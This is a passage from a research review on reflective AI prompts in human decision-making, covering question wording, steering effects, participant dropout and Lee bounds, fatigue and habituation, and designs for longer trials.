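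Ghosh and colleagues explain the result by the kind of thinking involved. They suggest that finding assumptions suits reviewing a plan, while imagining how a change would play out is harder. But the prompts also gave people different information. For the assumptions prompt, GPT-4o had written a likely assumption for each step, which participants chose from a list that also included a decoy. The what-if prompt was a template with no information about the plan. People using the assumptions prompt had to examine the assumptions behind only one step, but on average they looked at several. The what-if prompt focused people on a single step, so they could easily miss an error elsewhere in the plan.

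Twelve other people tried both prompts in interviews. Six preferred the assumptions prompt and four preferred the what-if prompt. One who preferred the assumptions prompt had not known how to start checking a draft until the prompt led them to a step where the AI had assumed information it didn't have.

### What clinicians want from a question

Fischer and colleagues adapted a list of Socratic questions used in teaching to decisions made with a computer's forecast. Their taxonomy has ten kinds of question. Some are about the program, such as whether the clinician would suggest the same treatment if the patient were five years older. Others are about the clinician's own assumptions, or about whether a particular fact is relevant. The spine clinicians who tried the questions were specialists, so they could say whether they had learned anything new from a question.

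Fischer and colleagues used the six interviews to identify five conditions for a useful question. It has to fit the case, raise something that isn't already part of the clinician's routine, be possible to answer and act on, come at the right time and not demand too much. Asking about earlier surgery failed the second condition because clinicians always check that. But some clinicians said even a routine question could serve as a reminder at the end of a long day, or help a beginner who didn't know that an operation 20 years ago may hardly matter.

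Six people's opinions aren't enough to establish that such questions improve treatment, but the conditions are consistent with the experimental results. The question "How are Nike and ASICS connected?" doesn't meet the third condition for most people, and the what-if template made little use of the plan's details.

### Whether a question can steer as much as advice

Several of Fischer's questions contain a kind of advice. One is whether the patient's expectation of recovery could change from "no" to "yes", and it comes with a forecast that this would raise the expected effectiveness of surgery from 23.40% to 46.32%. This forecast is doubtful because finding that hopeful patients do better doesn't show that making a patient hopeful would improve the result.

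Fischer and colleagues also had a language model write questions. One began "Why would you prioritize conservative care despite concerns about recovery expectation" and listed two more concerns. A clinician who had chosen conservative care would probably read this as a criticism. A few of the model's questions mentioned facts that weren't in the patients' data, such as haemoglobin levels. People may be less likely to notice a false claim in a question than in a statement, because they try to answer the question instead of checking its premise.

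Even an open question can steer people by its choice of subject. "What would you miss about your present job?" and "What could you learn in the new one?" both leave the answer to the person, but most people would expect them to lead to different decisions. Researchers could measure this directly:

steering = share choosing A after a prompt that favours A − share choosing A after a prompt that favours B

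As an invented example, suppose 60% of people accept the new job after the question about learning and 45% after the question about what they would miss. The choice of question then changes the acceptance rate by 15 percentage points. If 65% accepted after advice to take the job and 40% after advice against it, advice would change the rate by 25 points, and the questions would have a little over half as much influence.

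None of these experiments measured steering in this way, but there are reasons to expect some questions to have a large effect. On flawed statements, Danry's questions moved people towards the AI's verdict more than the AI's explanations did. Wording can also change how far people follow advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on an AI more when it gave persuasive or narrative explanations than when it gave only a prediction. The increase came largely from people following wrong predictions, and their accuracy hardly changed.

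Steering by question may also be harder to notice. People who get a recommendation know that it came from the AI and can ask what it is based on, but people who answer a leading question may think of the conclusion as their own. Because people tend to stick with conclusions they reach themselves, this is helpful when the conclusion is right and dangerous when it is wrong. Sabouri and colleagues suggest telling users about the style, for instance by offering Socratic questions as a "reflection mode" that people can switch on. But users wouldn't learn from that label that a particular question leans one way.

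### What would settle how much wording matters

Researchers would first have to separate a prompt's wording from the information it contains. For each decision, they would choose one relevant fact and put it into a statement, a leading question, a what-if and a counter-argument, with several wordings of each. They would also write an open question that leaves the fact out. Before the trial, they would show the prompts to other people and ask which answer the writer seemed to favour. If most readers can tell, the prompt is advice, however it is phrased.

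The trial would then pair every wording with every decision, using equal numbers of true and false claims. Half of the prompts would lean towards the right answer and half towards the wrong one, so researchers could see whether people were judging the fact or following the hint. It would be safest to write the prompts in advance, because a live chatbot may not use its assigned style. The career agent, for example, did not challenge people as instructed.

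The most useful result would be a comparison of how much accuracy varies between prompt styles and how much it varies between wordings of the same style. If the styles differ by 10 points on average and the wordings within each by 3, designers can choose a style and not worry much about the exact sentence. If the wordings differ more than the styles, a finding that "Socratic questions don't work" is weak evidence about the next Socratic question somebody writes, and designers would have to test their own sentences.

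## How fatigue and dropout distort the results

A well-worded question may help people the first time but annoy them by the tenth, and some will leave the experiment before then. People use "fatigue" to describe four separate problems here, which look different in the data.

| Problem | What happens | What the data would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | One decision takes more work | Longer times and higher workload ratings, even on the first decision |
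| Tiredness | People run down during a session | Answers get worse or shorter towards the end, and recover after a rest |
| Quitting | People leave the study | Fewer finishers in one arm than in another |
| Wearing off | People get used to the prompt | The prompt helps less over days or weeks, and a rest doesn't restore its effect, though a new prompt might |

Fatigue is easy to confuse with a prompt losing its effect over time. An insurance clerk who sees the question "What might make this wrong?" beside every claim might type "nothing" on Friday afternoon. If the clerk answers properly on Monday morning, the clerk was tired. If the answer is still "nothing", the prompt has lost its effect. Researchers also need to randomize the order of decisions, because the later ones may otherwise be harder.

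A prompt can lose its effect even if it isn't hard work. In Ghosh and colleagues' writing tasks, people reported a similar workload with and without prompts. But each person did only five tasks, too few to show whether anyone would still read the prompt after fifty.

### Who stayed in BIT's experiment

Dropout is easiest to see in BIT's experiment. Among people who started, 94% of those without AI finished, compared with 83% of those for whom the chat was optional, 70% of those whose chatbot gave answers and 65% of those whose chatbot asked reflective questions. BIT attributes the higher dropout to the extra time and effort of the compulsory chats, in which each reply took between one and ten seconds to appear.

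Many of these people left too early to be tired. Across the four arms, 5,108 people started and 1,112 didn't finish. BIT's count of people who answered each question falls from 4,516 for the magazine question to 4,080 for the trolley problem. If the questions came in that order, 592 people, more than half of those who left, had gone before answering any of them. BIT doesn't split these counts by arm, and some of the 592 may have failed an attention check.

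People who finished were younger on average than those who dropped out, less likely to have a job and more likely to have an income above the median. The arms still looked fairly similar at the end, with an average age of 49 without AI and 46 with the reflective agent. But BIT warns that it can't rule out differences in things it didn't measure, and patience is an obvious candidate.

In a hypothetical trial, half the people are patient and choose badly 20% of the time, while the other half are impatient and choose badly 50% of the time. Without AI, everyone finishes and 35% of choices are bad. A reflective agent changes nobody's choices but causes 70% of the impatient people, and none of the patient ones, to quit. Among the 65% who finish, only 27% of choices are bad. The agent appears to have reduced bad choices by 8 percentage points, but the whole drop comes from impatient people leaving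 the trial.

If this happened in BIT's experiment, dropout made the reflective agent look better than it was, and the agent still led to no better choices in the hotel and taxi scenarios. But some people may have left because they had work to do, and they might have chosen better than those who stayed.

BIT then removed the fastest 5% of finishers from each arm, presumably to exclude people who clicked through without reading. This can distort the comparison further by removing different kinds of people from different arms, because the arm affects both how fast people go and who finishes. Someone who rushes through the plain questionnaire will be among the fastest 5% that BIT removes. With the reflective agent, the same person might have quit at the first compulsory chat, so the fastest 5% there may include people who read everything but are fast readers.

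Leaving out the fastest people probably did little to distort the results here. BIT also ran the analysis on everyone who answered each question, including the fastest people, and most of the results barely changed. For example, the answer-giving chatbot reduced the sunk cost gap by 12.7 points in that analysis and by 13.1 in the main one. An exception is the median births estimate among people without AI who had seen the number 100, which is 4,000 with everyone included and about 590 without the fastest. A few dozen extra people shouldn't move a median that far, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.

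The table of finishers also contains an error. In the arm with the optional chat, the count rises from 1,072 to 1,081 after the removal, which is impossible. The second figure should probably be 1,018, because the four arms would then add up to the 3,793 people BIT reports.

### Working out the worst case

To check how much damage the dropout could have done, BIT adapted a method that the economist David Lee published in 2009. Lee bounds make two arms comparable by trimming the one that kept more people. In BIT's experiment, 94.2% of people finished without AI and 64.8% finished with the reflective agent. If the agent only ever drove people away, the no-AI finishers include some who would have quit if they had met the agent. Their share is:

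share to trim = (94.2 − 64.8) / 94.2 = 31.2%

Nobody knows which no-AI finishers to remove, so the method tries both extremes. Suppose that 40% of the no-AI finishers and 30% of the reflective agent's finishers chose badly (invented figures). Before anyone is removed, the agent looks 10 points better. Of every 1,000 no-AI finishers, 400 chose badly, and the method removes 312 of the 1,000.

| Who the method removes | Bad choices left | Share choosing badly | Effect of the agent, at 30% |
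|---|---|---|---|
| 312 people who chose well | 400 of 688 | 58% | 28 points better |
| 312 people who chose badly | 88 of 688 | 13% | 17 points worse |

If we ignore chance variation, the true effect lies between these extremes. This effect applies only to people who would have finished in either arm, not to those who quit because of the agent.

The method needs random assignment and monotonicity, the assumption that the agent may make people quit but doesn't keep anyone who would otherwise have left. Someone who finds a plain questionnaire dull but enjoys chatting to Pip would violate this assumption. There can't be many such people in BIT's data, because only 5.8% of people quit without AI. Even if all of them would have stayed for the agent, they would make up at most 9% of its finishers (5.8 / 64.8).

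BIT reports that in the worst case some of its results could shrink substantially or even reverse. Its bias scores are especially vulnerable because each compares two versions of a scenario, and the worst case can affect both at once. In the taxi scenario, 65% of people without AI chose the less reliable route after a missed flight, compared with 31% of those who got answers. If we assume that equal shares of people left in both versions, trimming the no-AI arm to match puts that 65% between 53% and 88%, so people who got answers still did at least 22 points better. But the gap between the two versions, which was 32 points without AI, could be anywhere from 8 to 78 points after trimming. At 8 points, it would be smaller than the 10-point gap among people who got answers.

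Dropout matters much less when comparing the chatbot that gave answers with the one that asked questions, since 70% and 65% of people finished. Correcting for that gap means trimming only about 7% of the group given answers, which could raise the share who chose the worse taxi route after a missed flight from 31% to 33% at most. The share was 66% with the chatbot that asked questions. The two groups also took almost the same time, with medians of 9 minutes 49 seconds and 9 minutes 48 seconds.

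### Giving every arm the same number of minutes

The comparison with no AI lacks that advantage. The reflective agent added nearly four minutes to the typical survey, and extra time can change people's choices regardless of how they spend it. They may notice something they missed, or get bored and answer carelessly.

The remedy is to give every arm a task of equal length, as Li and colleagues did with seven minutes of video, writing or conversation. They recruited 1,465 people and analysed 1,173, and the arms did not differ significantly in how many people they lost. The kinds of people lost may still have differed, since a dull video and a demanding chat may put off different people. The analysis also included only groups in which all three members finished, so one person leaving could exclude two others.

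Schimpf and colleagues made people spend at least 20 minutes on the career questionnaire, and conversations with the coach averaged 21.9 minutes, so those two arms are well matched on time. The people without support had no minimum time. It also matters when researchers start counting dropouts. Dropout did not differ between the arms, but that test covers only the two weeks between the first session and the follow-up. It leaves out the 89 of 517 participants who had not passed the first session's attention check. Anyone who gave up on the long questionnaire is probably among those 89.

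Dropout distorts results less if it happens before the trial groups begin to differ. In the career trial that Nepal and colleagues analysed, 37 of the 222 people assigned to the agent never began a conversation with it. Most of them dropped out early, and the programme opened with four days of surveys for everyone, so they can't have left because the agent annoyed them.

Comparing reflection with a video of the same length shows whether reflection is a better use of seven minutes, but someone deciding whether to switch on a reflective agent also wants to know whether it is worth seven extra minutes. A trial can answer both questions by including one control arm with a time-matched task and another with no task.

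### How much questioning people will put up with

Outside a paid experiment, people can ignore a reflective agent or switch it off, so their patience limits how much good it can do. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested this with 24 people, who each did eight short writing tasks in about an hour. In six of the tasks, the chatbot made its help harder to get, for instance by requiring prompts of at least 20 words or hiding its reply after 15 seconds. In one of the six, it replied only with questions, much like a reflective agent.

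All six designs raised people's workload and took longer than an ordinary chatbot and, on average, longer than writing without AI. With the questioning chatbot, a task took about six minutes instead of three, but people later scored 0.78 out of 1 for recalling what they had written, compared with 0.38 for the ordinary chatbot and 0.88 for writing without AI. So the questions kept people involved in their writing, but no more than writing without AI would have.

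Some participants got around the rules. One reached the 20-word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters to an ordinary request, and another pasted in text the chatbot had already written. Logs might look like this when the effect of a prompt wears off, because people still do what it requires but have stopped thinking about it. Chen and Gero varied the order of the designs, which spreads any tiredness evenly across them. But each person used each design only once, so the study can't show what happens with repetition.

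Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026), in *Drag or Traction*, describe "friction fatigue" in one of six designers who used an AI to generate product ideas. The designers had four seven-minute tasks. The AI's ideas appeared normally in the first task, with every second word hidden in the second, slowly one word at a time in the third, and as cryptic metaphors in the fourth. During the last task, a designer with seven years' experience said "This is where I would tap out". The researchers suggest that the effort had built up over the session.

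But every designer got the metaphors last, and Kocaballi and colleagues acknowledge that the metaphors may simply have been the hardest version. Their descriptions of this designer also conflict. In one passage the designer adapts to the two earlier obstacles, but in a summary table the designer rejects both. Another designer produced the most ideas with the metaphors. The study provides little evidence of tiredness, but it is a reason to test for it properly.

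Annoyance may do harm even when people carry on. *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (Choi, Phung and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials in a four-week online programming course where students could ask an AI for hints about faulty code. In the first, 34 students got a reflection prompt before each hint, after it or not at all. Those prompted after the hint answered only 18 of 48 prompts, and 11 of those answers mostly commented on the hint. Students answered significantly more often when the prompt came first, perhaps because they still needed the hint. They rated 54% of hints helpful when the prompt came first and 61% when there was no prompt, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

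In the second trial, every student who asked for a hint first saw a question about what the bug might be. One group also saw questions about how the bug affected the program and how to fix it. This group suggested fixes significantly more often but rated the hints as helpful significantly less often. Neither trial found a difference in how well students solved the problems. Choi and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between the quality of reflection and satisfaction with the AI.

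The second trial is weak evidence for this. The longer prompt asked for a fix, so students wrote more fixes. The system also based its hints on what students wrote, so the two groups got different hints. A student who has already found the bug and a fix has less to learn from a hint and may rate it lower for that reason. The analysis also treats 381 ratings from at most 64 students as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

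If the trade-off is real, designers have to consider how many people will keep using a prompt as well as how much it helps them:

benefit across all users = share who keep using the prompt × benefit to those who do

As a hypothetical example, if a demanding prompt raises accuracy by 8 points for the 35% of users who keep it on, the average gain across all users is 2.8 points. A mild prompt that raises accuracy by 4 points for the 80% who keep it on has a larger average gain of 3.2 points.

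Questions can also make a task easier. *Actor's Note* (2026) describes a tool that read an actor's script and offered daily questions about the character. Twenty-nine actors kept a diary in the character's voice, partly with the questions and partly without. With the questions, they found writing less of a burden and started after about 142 seconds instead of 228, though their total writing time did not differ significantly. The actors had to write the diary either way, so the questions saved them from having to find a subject. But a question adds work for someone who wants a hotel recommendation.

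### Whether prompts wear off

The worry that prompts become less effective with repetition rests mainly on an analogy with computer warnings. De Jong (2026) uses this analogy in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* to argue that people who keep seeing the same prompt will learn to answer it without thinking, which psychologists call habituation. This is an argument rather than a finding about reflection prompts, which researchers have mostly tested in single sessions.

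The analogy with security warnings suits some prompts better than others. People learn to dismiss security warnings because they look the same every time and are nearly always false alarms. A fixed question beside AI advice that is right nine times in ten is similar, because people who look for a mistake will usually find nothing, and they may stop looking sooner as the AI improves. A question about someone's own job offer is different, since a new offer needs a new answer. Varying the wording may also help. De Jong cites a brain-imaging study in which people habituated less to warnings that changed their appearance.

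Shorter answers could also be a good sign, because a person who has learned to look for hidden assumptions has less to write when the prompt appears. De Jong fears instead that people will come to reflect only when the software prompts them. Researchers have to remove the prompt to find out which has happened. In Kang's *Stop Writing for Me* (2026), actors who no longer had the diary questions reported still recalling them or inventing similar ones, with an average rating of 4.87 out of 7, but they were judging their own habits.

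A few studies of reflection with AI have lasted weeks, but none of them tested whether the prompts' effects wore off. The closest, *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026), followed 25 psychotherapy students for five weeks. After each practice session with a simulated patient, a program chose one of four review activities at random. The activities differed in whether students saw AI feedback and whether they reflected on the whole session or on particular things they had said.

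Students completed only 1 of 48 reflections on whole sessions and 16 of 88 on particular remarks, though a software fault hid some of the session prompts. They rated reflecting on particular remarks with AI feedback as the most useful activity, at 5.90 out of 7, against 4.61 for reflecting on the session without feedback. This runs against the trade-off in the programming course, but students gave ratings after only 91 of 171 practice sessions, and the keener ones may have rated more. Louie and colleagues averaged their results over the five weeks, so it is unclear whether students skipped more prompts later on, though some found the AI's feedback repetitive.

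Other studies show no clear decline. In *ReflectEd* (2025), the average quality of learners' reflections rose between the first and fifth day, from 1.90 to 2.20 on a four-level scale with ordinary prompts and from 1.86 to 2.89 with more demanding ones. Improvement from practice could hide any decline in the prompts' effect over so short a time. *SocraticAI* (2025) reports that about 75% of students in a computing course consistently gave reflective responses to an AI tutor over three weeks, but it describes no comparison group.

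The clearest sign of people disengaging comes from a different kind of chatbot. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people discussed news with an AI over four weeks, and their passive agreement with it rose from 23.0% to 28.5%. In *GROW* (2026), some students stopped using an AI coach once it became optional, mostly because they were busy with coursework.

### A trial that lasts long enough

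*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) calls for experiments over several sessions, partly because nobody knows whether a questioning AI would avoid the damage that ready answers can do to people's persistence. The method that Louie and colleagues used, randomising at each use, would suit such an experiment. Suppose that insurance clerks decide 20 claims a week with AI advice for eight weeks, and an audit later shows which decisions were right. For a random half of the claims, the screen would ask "what might make this wrong?" before the clerk decides. Each week, researchers would calculate:

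effect of the prompt = accuracy on claims with it − accuracy on claims without it

If the prompt wears off, its measured effect will be smaller by the last week. But the effect would also shrink if clerks learned to ask the question themselves, because they would then do better on claims shown without the prompt too. The trial therefore needs a separate group that never sees the question. If the prompted clerks end up more accurate than this group on both kinds of claim, they have learned from the prompt, and if they are no better on either, it has worn off.

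In the fifth week, half of the prompted clerks would get a new wording of the question. If the effect returned for them but not for the others, the clerks had grown used to the old wording. The claims would appear in random order, so comparing early with late ones on the same day would show tiredness. Whenever the question didn't appear, clerks would do an equally long but irrelevant check, such as confirming the claimant's address.

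To limit dropout, the researchers would have everyone try the prompt for a day before assigning them to groups, so that most people who can't stand it would leave first. Clerks could switch the prompt off later, but the researchers would still count their decisions in the group they started in. The audit makes this possible because the insurer records every decision anyway.

If clerks decide about 70% of claims correctly, the trial would need about 260 prompted clerks to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop in the prompt's effect from 10 percentage points in one week to 5 in another. It would need more if the prompt helps some clerks much more than others.
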